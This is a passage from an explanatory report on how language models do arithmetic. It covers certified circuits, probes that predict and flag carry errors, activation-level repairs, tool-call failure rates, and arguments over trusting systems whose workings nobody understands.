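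Verifiers normally analyse one network, but this task requires comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore make a copy of the network and fix everything outside the circuit in that copy at constant values. They join the copy to the original so that both receive the same input, and ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If the verifier proves that there is none, then for every input z in the region

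‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars stand for the distance between the two sets of scores. The search for a circuit begins with the whole network and tries to remove one component after another. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary search that checks the same tolerance on sample inputs. They used small image networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and the view from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The regions consisted of slightly altered versions of the images.

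| Images | Ordinary circuits that met the bound throughout | Average size, ordinary and proved | Average time, ordinary and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 50 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

All the circuits from the new method meet the bound, because the search keeps only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, so the main drawback is the extra computing time.

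A second version of the method addresses the dependence on ablation that Miller and colleagues found. It lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could take for some input in the region, instead of fixing them at zero or at their averages. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with standard ablations passed this test, depending on the images and the ablation.

All of this proves only that the circuit agrees with the network, not that the network is right. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1, a certified circuit's output must be close to that wrong output. The compact proofs for networks that find the largest number, by contrast, bound the network's accuracy. Agreement also doesn't establish what the circuit's components compute, or that no other circuit could be certified.

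The method relies on slightly altered inputs, so, like local robustness, it doesn't suit sums well. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

### Circuits that survive a change of data

Hadad and colleagues certify a circuit after choosing the inputs to study. A slightly different set of inputs might have led to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that small changes to the data would not affect the result.

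The method works with any existing way of finding circuits. It makes 1,000 reduced copies of the data by randomly deleting examples, searches for a circuit in each copy, and counts how often each component appears. In the main image experiments, each example had a 60 percent chance of deletion. A component went into the certified circuit if its estimated chance of appearing was above 95 percent, after allowing for sampling error. The method leaves out components for which the searches give inconsistent results.

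The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose that somebody replaces one example. This can affect a search only if the example survives the deletion, which happens 40 percent of the time. A component included in more than 95 percent of searches would therefore still appear in more than 55 percent, which is a majority. With two replacements, at least one survives 64 percent of the time, and the majority is no longer certain. In general, for an inclusion threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of changes r that the guarantee covers is

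r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives r = 1. In other experiments, Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes. At the same threshold, a guarantee for 59 changes would require deleting 99 percent of the examples each time, which works only with a large dataset.

The certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they were right 95 percent of the time using 34 percent of the network's components, while ordinary circuits were right 83 percent of the time using 70 percent. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 percent and the ordinary ones 60 percent.

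However, the full network gets only 7 percent of ImageNet-A right, so a circuit that gets 94 percent right is hardly behaving like the network it is supposed to explain. Each circuit is also specific to one class of object and is tested only on pictures of that class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

The results for GPT-2 are easier to interpret. On the "John and Mary" sentences and the task of completing a later year, the full model, the ordinary circuits and the certified circuits were always right on prompts like those used in the search. The certified circuits had 58 and 75 percent fewer connections than the ordinary ones.

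Stability is useful because an explanation that changes when one example changes is poor evidence. But stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a search method that made the same mistake every time would also be stable. The guarantee also applies only when a few examples change, so it doesn't cover a move from short sums to long ones, which would replace them all.

### From correlation to proof

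*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about models by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which goes from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a particular run. Someone deciding how far to rely on a model needs a slightly different scale, because they care most about where the model will fail.

| Evidence | What researchers have done | What remains open |
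|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Found a pattern in the activations, or read a quantity from them with a probe | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | Changed a component and seen the answer change as the explanation predicts | Whether other explanations fit equally well, and whether this one holds for other inputs |
| Prediction of new errors | Said in advance which untested inputs the model will get wrong, and been right | Whether the predictions hold for other kinds of input |
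| Proof | Derived a bound from the weights that covers every input in a stated range | Anything outside that range |

Interventions can mislead without good controls. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points to earlier research in which patching changed the answer through a normally dormant pathway, so the experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism the model wasn't using. It recommends pairing each intervention with a matched control at the same place. Kantamneni and Tegmark used this kind of control when they fitted their helix to numbers in shuffled order and found that the resulting helix had no effect.

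Successful predictions can also mislead. Li and colleagues used only the training settings to predict how their bracket networks would behave, without any account of the mechanism. A prediction supports an explanation only if rival explanations would have led to a different prediction.

Researchers have tested the main accounts of addition in language models, including the circles in GPT-J and Llama, the partial rules, the digit circuits and the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by changing something inside the model. In each case the answers changed roughly as expected, mostly on short sums. The transfer between two-number and three-number sums is further evidence that Llama 3.1 8B reuses much of the same machinery for both, but it doesn't show which of the competing descriptions of that machinery is right.

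Wen and colleagues' account of carries partly predicts errors, but they chose its noise level to fit the same errors it explains.

Proof exists only for much smaller networks and simpler tasks. For ordinary addition with carries, nobody has a proof based on the mechanism, even for the small networks that Quirke and colleagues trained.

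## Has knowledge of the mechanism helped to predict, detect or repair errors?

An explanation of how a model adds could be useful before anyone turns it into a proof. Researchers might use it to choose which sums to test, detect that a particular answer is wrong, or find the component that caused the mistake. They have tried all three on small open models. To judge what they gained, we need to know how well someone could have done without looking inside the model, for example by sorting its wrong answers, asking it again or using a calculator.

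### Guessing the carry

The idea in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead for carries came from probes on Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, another open model. When these models were about to write the hundreds digit of a sum, the probes identified the tens digit from the activations much more accurately than the units digit, which they got right less than 24 percent of the time.

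In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits to 28. Four units digits add up to at most 36, so they can send a carry of 0 to 3 into the tens column. The total there is therefore between 28 and 31, and the carry into the hundreds is either 2 or 3. A model that can't take the units into account has to guess whether the answer begins with an 8 or a 9. The units add up to 21, which raises the tens to 30, so the correct answer is 901. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the same model would have to guess between a 7 and an 8.

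The researchers assume that such guesses are right half the time. With four numbers, the tens digits can have 37 different totals, from 0 to 36, and nine of these force a guess. The predicted accuracy for the first digit is therefore

(28 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 87.8 percent.

This calculation treats all 37 totals as equally likely, which they aren't. With two random digits, for example, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten and a total of 18 only one time in a hundred. The last digit of the total, however, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. When a model adds k numbers, with k no greater than 10, k − 1 of those last digits force a guess. The hypothesis therefore implies an accuracy on random sums of

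1 − (k − 1)/20.

| Numbers added | Prediction in the paper | Prediction for random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% |

When adding two numbers with no worked example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got the first digit right 92.2 percent of the time, Mistral 7B 94.0 percent and Gemma 2 9B 98.8 percent. The paper describes its prediction as an upper bound, but Gemma 2 9B exceeded it on either calculation. For longer sums, the paper reports that the models followed the predicted decline closely up to about eight numbers, then did worse than predicted.

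A more demanding test is whether the hypothesis predicts which sums the models get wrong. The researchers wrote sets of 100 two-number sums with different patterns of carrying. All three models got the first digit right at least 96 percent of the time when the tens digits did not add up to 9, but accuracy fell, as predicted, when they did.

| Tens digits add up to 9 | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
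|---|---|---|---|
| Units produce a carry (246 + 155) | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Units produce no carry (256 + 142) | 75% | 71% | 80% |

But a model with no information about the units would average 50 percent over these two sets, even if it always made the same choice and so got one set entirely right and the other entirely wrong. The three models averaged between about 72 and 87 percent, so they seem to have some information about the units. The blurred estimate of the carry that Wen and colleagues propose would explain this better than a strict limit of one column.

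The researchers also confirmed that the tens column supplies a carry. In Gemma 2 9B, they copied the activations of the "tens" neurons from 347 + 482 into a run on 347 + 231. Because 4 + 8 produces a carry, the hundreds digit should have changed from 5 to 6. Across 200 such transplants, the probability of the hundreds digit that includes the carry rose by 48.8 percentage points.

Llama 3 reads digits in groups of three, so the researchers tested it on six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634. Here the hundreds digits add up to 9, and a carry from the tens raises the total to 10. Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 48 percent of sums of this kind, compared with 67 percent when the hundreds digits produced the carry on their own and 79 percent when there were no carries. The hypothesis therefore correctly predicted errors in a model that reads numbers differently from the models it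 was based on.

These errors could largely have been predicted without probes. Bie and colleagues found the same weak spot in much stronger models just by sorting their wrong answers. Anyone who knows that a model writes from left to right might also suspect that it would miss carries from further right. The probes mainly added the idea of a sharp cutoff after one column, which is the part of the hypothesis that fits the results least well.

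### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A tester who has measured a model's accuracy on questions like "12 × 34 =" would have one reason to expect similar accuracy on word problems if the model used the same neurons for both. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for shared neurons in three Llama 3 models by giving them the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code.

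For each format, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by how much patching each one changed the answer. The three rankings agreed most closely on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the formats appear to share a small core of important neurons. To test this, the researchers fixed all the other later-layer MLP neurons at their average activations and left attention and the earlier layers running normally. The model kept nearly all of its performance in addition and subtraction once the shared set included the neurons that ranked in the top 100 to 500 of each layer in every format. Switching off the shared neurons did far more damage than switching off the same number of random ones.

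The models' accuracy nevertheless differed greatly between formats. In multiplication, with answers below 1,000, it was as follows.

| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Llama 3 8B gets about one product in 30 wrong in code but more than one in three wrong in words, so testing it only in code would miss the higher error rate. Each format therefore still needs testing, even though the formats share neurons. The rest of the model has to work out from the text which numbers to multiply, and errors can occur there before the shared neurons are involved. A weakness in the shared neurons might well appear in every format, so testers who found a fault in one format would have a reason to check for it in the others. Naganna and colleagues did not test whether such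 weaknesses appear across formats, because they identified the neurons using only questions that the model got right.

### Flagging wrong answers

A user who knows which kinds of sums a model tends to get wrong may still want to know whether a particular answer is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested whether wrong answers could be detected from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The model got about 1 percent of 319,972 sums of three-digit numbers wrong, and in all but one of those errors the hundreds digit was wrong. The researchers therefore recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes that digit, and trained several detectors to predict whether the digit would be correct.

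Some detectors combined two probes, one that read the digit the model was about to write and one that read the correct digit, and flagged an error if the two disagreed. The researchers also built a probe based on the circle of 10. This probe reduces the activations to a point on a plane and reads the digit from the point's angle. It read digits about as well as much larger probes, so knowing about the circles made the probe simpler but not more accurate. For their later experiments, the researchers chose a small neural network that they had trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers, which didn't require understanding how Gemma adds.

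Most of the detectors were more than 90 percent accurate, and some came close to 95 percent, but half of the answers in the test set were wrong. If a detector correctly classified 95 percent of right answers and 95 percent of wrong ones, then in 100,000 ordinary sums it would flag about 990 of the 1,040 wrong answers and about 4,950 right ones, so about five out of six flags would be false alarms.

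The detectors also worked outside bare sums, though less well. Although trained only on bare sums, they were about 85 percent accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as a short equation. When the model wrote its steps freely, the best detector was 72 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. The probes also worked on Phi-3, another small model.

### Asking again

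The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps from word problems, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors, or 11.8 percent, and kept all 22 right answers. Telling the model that the step was definitely wrong worked slightly less well, as it corrected 16 errors and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

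The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of redoing every step without a detector. When the model wrote its steps in the required format, 94.1 percent were right. Correcting 11.8 percent of the rest would raise that by only 0.7 percentage points, and the gain would disappear if the model spoiled more than about one right step in 135. A detector could therefore be useful mainly for leaving most right answers unchanged. However, 22 right answers are far too few to show whether the model would spoil one in 135.

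Another option is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If Gemma's errors were independent, the majority of three attempts would be wrong on about 0.03 percent of sums, compared with 1 percent for a single attempt. But a vote doesn't help with a sum that the model consistently gets wrong, or one where its carry is no better than a guess. Gemma failed to correct 88 percent of the flagged errors on its second attempt, which suggests many of them are persistent, although seeing its first answer may have influenced the second. Nobody has compared these detectors with a majority vote on the same sums.

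A calculator would beat all of these methods here, because each step has the form a + b = c and a few lines of code can check it exactly. A detector would be more valuable for work that is harder to check, but reliable examples of errors to train it on would also be harder to collect.

### Tracing a faulty step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that looking inside helps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they compared their error detector directly with simpler ones. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work out expressions such as (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)) step by step, and used circuit tracing to draw a graph of the units that influenced each step. The units came from transcoders, which approximate the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 units but uses only 128 at a time. They then summarized each graph in numbers, such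 as how many units were active and how strongly, and trained a classifier on these numbers to tell right steps from wrong ones.

The scores below are the percentage of times each method ranked a wrong step as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 50.

| Method | Arithmetic | True-or-false logic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of influences | 92.5 | 75.9 | 70.2 |
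| Best score from the model's output probabilities | 76.5 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Better of two simple probes | 54.4 | 53.6 | 56.0 |

The graphs clearly did better than the output probabilities, which take no account of the mechanism, but it is less certain that they would beat a well-designed probe. The probes here were barely better than guessing, whereas those on Gemma were over 90 percent accurate. Zhao and colleagues mostly averaged the activations over a whole step, while the Gemma researchers read them at the equals sign. The kinds of error also differed, since a model can get the order of operations wrong even if it adds perfectly.

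False alarms are again a serious problem. To catch 95 percent of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier has to flag 37 percent of the right ones. Only 1.2 percent of the steps were wrong, so it raises about 32 false alarms for every error it catches.

The classifier also needed training on each kind of task. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on the word problems, worse than the output probabilities. Training it on all three tasks together brought its score back to 70.6. They think the method takes too much computation for practical use and present it as a way to study errors. They did not compare it with asking the model again or taking a vote among several answers. They also used an ordinary program to help label which arithmetic steps were wrong.

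### Repairing an error

The graphs did lead to a repair. On the expression above, the model correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the faulty step, and the researchers traced it to an unusually active unit that they associated with multiplication. When they set this unit to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a unit that was not active enough.

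This supports the explanation of those two errors but doesn't establish how often such a repair would work. Suppressing multiplication helps when the next step should be an addition, but would presumably cause mistakes when it should be a multiplication. An engineer would have to know which operation was needed, and someone who knows that can already write the correct next step.

The best-known repair of this kind involves the error of treating 9.11 as larger than 9.8. In 2024 Transluce, a research lab, reported that an open Llama model made this error while neurons associated with dates and Bible verses were active, and that switching off such neurons led it to the right answer. The explanation is appealing because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. But a model might need the same neurons to put verses or dates in order, so switching them off could make it worse at those tasks.

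In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) repaired the same mistake in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by intervening on its attention heads. The model made the error when the question came in a chat or question-and-answer format, but not in a simpler one. Intervening on any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 fixed it completely, while intervening on seven or fewer had no effect. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and odd-numbered ones do other work. Nothing in the model's design gives even-numbered heads a different role, so this surprising claim needs independent confirmation. A user could avoid the error without knowing anything about the heads by asking the question in the simpler format.

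Naganna and colleagues report the highest repair rates. For calculations that Llama 3 8B got right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions. For multiplication the rate was 80 to 85 percent, and randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing. For division, copying the activations of more neurons from a run in code sometimes corrected fewer errors, possibly because some of those neurons were specific to code.

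Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because it uses the shared neurons wrongly in one format, not because it has a separate mechanism for each. That may be true, but the successful run had already worked out the answer, and the transplanted activations may have contained it. The method also has little practical use as a repair, because it requires a run in which the same model gets the same calculation right, and anyone who knows which run is right can use its answer. For multiplication, asking Llama 3 8B in code gives 96.9 percent accuracy without a transplant.

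### Small open models and large current ones

Nobody has yet shown any of these gains in a large current model. The detectors and repairs come from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models with at most about eight billion weights. The lookahead hypothesis extends to a model with 70 billion weights, but that model is also from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues changed an answer by intervening inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only to test an explanation, and they made a correct answer wrong.

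One obstacle is that outsiders can't read or change the activations of most commercial models. Another is the computing power required. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 high-end processors for a model with only eight billion weights. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes on short sums, which leaves fewer examples for training a detector. The known addition errors in stronger models are mostly in long sums, where a detector would have to follow many forward passes instead of reading the activations at one equals sign.

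Predictions are easier to apply to other models, because a tester can check them through a chat window. For example, if a commercial model did equally well whether or not the tens digits added up to 9, the lookahead hypothesis would fail for that model on sums of that length. If the model did worse when the tens digits added up to 9, the tester would have found a weakness, but would need more evidence to show that the model looks only one column ahead.

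## Can a model be relied on without being understood?

People can get correct sums from a model before researchers work out how it adds. Python, a common programming language, adds whole numbers of any practical length exactly, and people understand why. If the model uses Python for the sum, it no longer matters how accurately the network would have estimated the carries. Some philosophers go further and argue that people can be justified in trusting a process nobody understands if they have good evidence that it is reliable.

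### Giving the sum to a calculator

A developer can let a model call tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads next. For 47 + 25, the model might write a line of Python, and the software would return 72.

In the Google test of long sums, Bie and colleagues got the best results from the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum, but it still made some errors because it either did not run code or miscopied the result. The researchers do not report how often each happened.

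Python does only the addition. The model still has to call Python, pass it the right numbers and copy out the result. For two 75-digit numbers, that means copying 150 digits into the script and another 75 or 76 into the answer.

Suppose that a model skips the calculator with probability s. It is right with probability r when it uses the calculator and with probability q when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is then

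(1 − s)r + sq.

With s = 0.1 and r = 0.995, a model that gets 99 percent of short sums right unaided would be about 99.5 percent accurate on them. If it gets only half of very long sums right unaided, it would be about 94.6 percent accurate on those. Skipping the calculator therefore lowers accuracy most on the sums that the model does worst unaided.

Ordinary software can do more of the work. A developer can require the model to call Python for every sum, and can add code that compares the digits in the script with those in the question and copies the result into the answer. But this works only if the software can recognise the question as a sum and find the numbers in it. If the question asks how many pencils are left when a shop with 500 sells 12 boxes of 34, the model has to turn the words into 500 − 12 × 34. If it writes 500 − 12 + 34 instead, Python will evaluate that expression correctly,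 but the answer to the question will be wrong.

Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix the addition errors they found, but they doubt that correcting weaknesses one at a time will ever make a general-purpose system reliable, because nobody can anticipate them all.

### How often tool calls go wrong

The failure rates on deliberately difficult tasks are high. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool. Each tool returned a value that contradicted what a model was likely to remember from training, so it was easy to see whether the answer used the tool's value. Some of the results follow.

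| Model | No valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Used the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the most common failure was not making a valid tool call. When they made a call, Grok-4.3 used the result correctly about 98 percent of the time and Qwen3.6-27B about 99 percent. Soni let the models choose whether to call a tool, but developers can usually require it. Doing so might remove most of the failures if the skipped questions were no harder than the others.

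These figures probably overstate how often a calculator would fail in everyday use, because a model is unlikely to ignore a result that matches the answer it would have given anyway. The scores also depend on the grading method. Soni graded answers by majority vote of a simple program and two language models, and Grok-4.3 would have scored 80.7 percent if the program alone had been used.

On another 250 questions that needed no tool, Llama 3.1 70B still called one 78 percent of the time, while most of the models almost never did.

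A model can also pass the wrong values to a tool, and its accuracy can depend on the programming language. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), the open model watt-tool-70B got 97.5 percent of single calls to Python tools right, but 74 percent for JavaScript and 65 percent for Java. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which capable models passed on outdated values as chains of calls grew longer. In a long calculation, this could mean adding the next number to an old subtotal. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), when the user leaves out a value, models also tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it.

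Errors in the format of a tool call are easier to catch than errors in its meaning. Software rejects a call in the wrong format, and the model can try again, although *PruneTIR* (2026) reports that models often get stuck if they can't fix a failed call within a few attempts. Software can't check meaning, so a well-formed call for the wrong calculation produces no error message. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty has moved from the format of calls to their meaning.

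### Checking the answer with a separate program

Another option is to let the model produce an answer by any method and have a program check it. The simplest way to check a sum is to do it again, but then the user might as well take the program's answer and ignore the model's. Checking is more useful when it is much easier than solving. For example, a user who asks for two factors of 8,051 can confirm the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication, however long the factors took to find.

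There are also quick checks that catch only some errors. Casting out nines, an old example, compares the remainders that numbers leave when divided by 9. A number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. When GPT-5.2 gave 127 × 82 as 10314, this check would have exposed the error, because 127 and 82 each leave a remainder of 1, so their product must also leave 1, but 10314 leaves 0.

When a model adds two numbers, casting out nines catches every answer with a single carry error, because such an error puts the answer off by a power of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on), which is never divisible by 9. But it misses every sum whose only error is misalignment, because putting a zero on the end of a number doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9. For 555555 + 123456, the correct 679011 and the misaligned 5679006 both leave a remainder of 6. The check would therefore suit Claude Opus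 4.1, which mostly makes carry errors, much better than GPT-5, which mostly misaligns the numbers. An engineer has to know which errors to expect in order to choose a good partial check, but only has to sort the model's wrong answers to find out.

In mathematics, a model can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program can check every step against fixed rules. The model can use any method to find the proof, including guesswork, because a faulty proof will not pass. A checked proof establishes one result and gives no assurance about the model's next answer, whereas the compact proofs bound how often a network is right.

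People then have to trust the checker, which is small enough for experts to examine, and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. The statement is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A theorem about differences could therefore be proved correctly and still not be the theorem the user wanted.

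Many tasks have no easy check. A program can confirm that every sentence quoted in a contract summary appears in the contract, but not that the summary includes every clause that matters. A lawyer would have to read the contract to be sure of that, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Similarly, a reader can confirm that a 300-page report mentions a certain risk by turning to the page a model cites, but has to read all 300 pages to confirm that the report never mentions it. The outcome of medical advice may not be known for months, and nobody will find out how the same patient would have done on another treatment.

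### Trusting a process because it is reliable

If nobody can check an answer, the remaining reason to believe it is that the process that produced it usually gets such things right. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this reasoning for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. A simulation has too many steps for a person to follow and check them all, but they argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce far more true results than false ones.

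They compare this to the case of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable, not because he has insight into how the process works. They call their version of this view computational reliabilism.

The view requires more than a run of successes, because people also need reasons to believe that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

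- Verification and validation, which test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result.
- The history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself.

A language model that does addition meets some of these requirements better than others. Validation is easy, since anyone can compare its answers with the correct sums. Verification, one of the stronger sources on the list, is harder. It means comparing a program with the mathematics it is supposed to carry out, and nobody wrote the network's method down in advance. Verifying a trained network would require much of the knowledge about its mechanism that researchers still lack.

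Robustness analysis is possible but can mislead. If GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agree on a long sum, they probably haven't misaligned the digits, because GPT-4o typically slips by three places and Gemini by one. But if both miss the same carry and get everything else right, they will agree on a wrong answer.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has objected that a single outrageous error may be reason enough to stop trusting a system, even if it barely changes the average. One example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. A navigation module reused from Ariane 4 failed because the rocket's horizontal speed was too large to store as a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The module had an excellent record on Ariane 4, but that rocket had a different flight path.

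Durán (2025) answers Humphreys in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error recurs when people run the system again under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic, and they should reconsider their trust. If it does not recur, it may have been bad luck. With random token selection turned off, a language model should give the same answer every time, so repeating the question shows little about whether an error is systematic. A tester would instead have to change the digits while keeping the pattern of carries.

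Durán also denies that high accuracy is always enough. He discusses a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. He rejects the claim that it was reliable, because nothing in it represented what makes someone a criminal and no scientific debate supported the findings. So even someone who defends trusting opaque systems can want some explanation of why a system should work. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise describes reliability as giving only "defeasible reasons" to act on a result, which new evidence can overturn.

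### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. If patients can reasonably take these drugs, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate model because nobody can explain it. *Lost in digitalization* calls this the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

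Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a mistaken explanation. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed they were wrong. Belief in a plausible mechanism had delayed the testing that would have spared many women a drastic operation.

The usual reply is that the evidence for a drug differs in kind. In a controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. The drug also stays the same, since an aspirin tablet sold next year will contain the same molecule. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes the further objection that drug effects are often said to carry over from trials to ordinary practice,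 while a model's performance can fall sharply even at another hospital in the same city.

Developers also keep changing their models. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after. The model gives them different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because retraining can make a model worse at some cases. The doctor also has no way of finding out what changed. Hatherley also cites evidence that updates disrupt people's sense of when to rely on a system, so they make worse decisions with it until they adjust.

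A hospital could avoid part of this problem by keeping one version of a model, testing it on the hospital's own patients, and testing again before accepting an update. That would make the model more like an approved drug. The tests would not cover unfamiliar kinds of patients, but drug trials have the same weakness, since patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial.

Doctors, however, usually know more about where a drug's record might not apply. They don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they do know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they take extra care with patients who have kidney disease. This partial knowledge of the mechanism is useful because it shows which patients are at risk. The equivalent for addition would be knowing that the model is prone to errors on sums with long runs of nines, without knowing everything else about how it adds.

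### The comparison with human calculators

People can't inspect their own brains either. Before electronic computers, organisations employed people to calculate tables of numbers, though nobody could have described what their neurons were doing. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that doctors often decide by intuition, and that people rarely demand the kind of explanation from doctors that they demand from AI. It also reports that explanations can make users overconfident and worse at noticing a model's major errors.

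A person may be wrong about how they added 36 and 59, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was. In some respects a model is easier to assess than a person, because it doesn't get tired, an exact copy behaves in the same way, and a tester can give it a million sums.

But we know much more about how people's abilities are related. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers can almost certainly multiply two-digit ones, and we can expect a mathematician who has proved new theorems to be able to add. We can therefore infer many of a person's untested abilities from a short test. Bie and colleagues point out that arithmetic and advanced mathematics are "strongly ordered" skills in people, whereas models have done well in mathematics competitions and still fail at addition. So a test that would be convincing for a person may be weak evidence about a model.

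People can also show their working so that others can check it. An accountant who adds a column on paper writes down the carry at each step, and a colleague can find the step that went wrong. A model can write out its working too, and each step is just as easy to check. Such a check is a reason to trust the checked steps, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer.

Another difference is that two human calculators will usually make different slips, so employers could have them do the same work separately and compare the results. Two copies of a model will tend to fail on the same sums. If millions of people use that model, they are all exposed to the same weaknesses.

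### Models that are interpretable by design

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people often accept opaque models when they don't need to. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

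Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS relies on more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The simpler model is also less exposed to typing errors. If each of 130 answers has a 1 percent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

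Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability, at least for data that already consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it helped the team find faults in the data.

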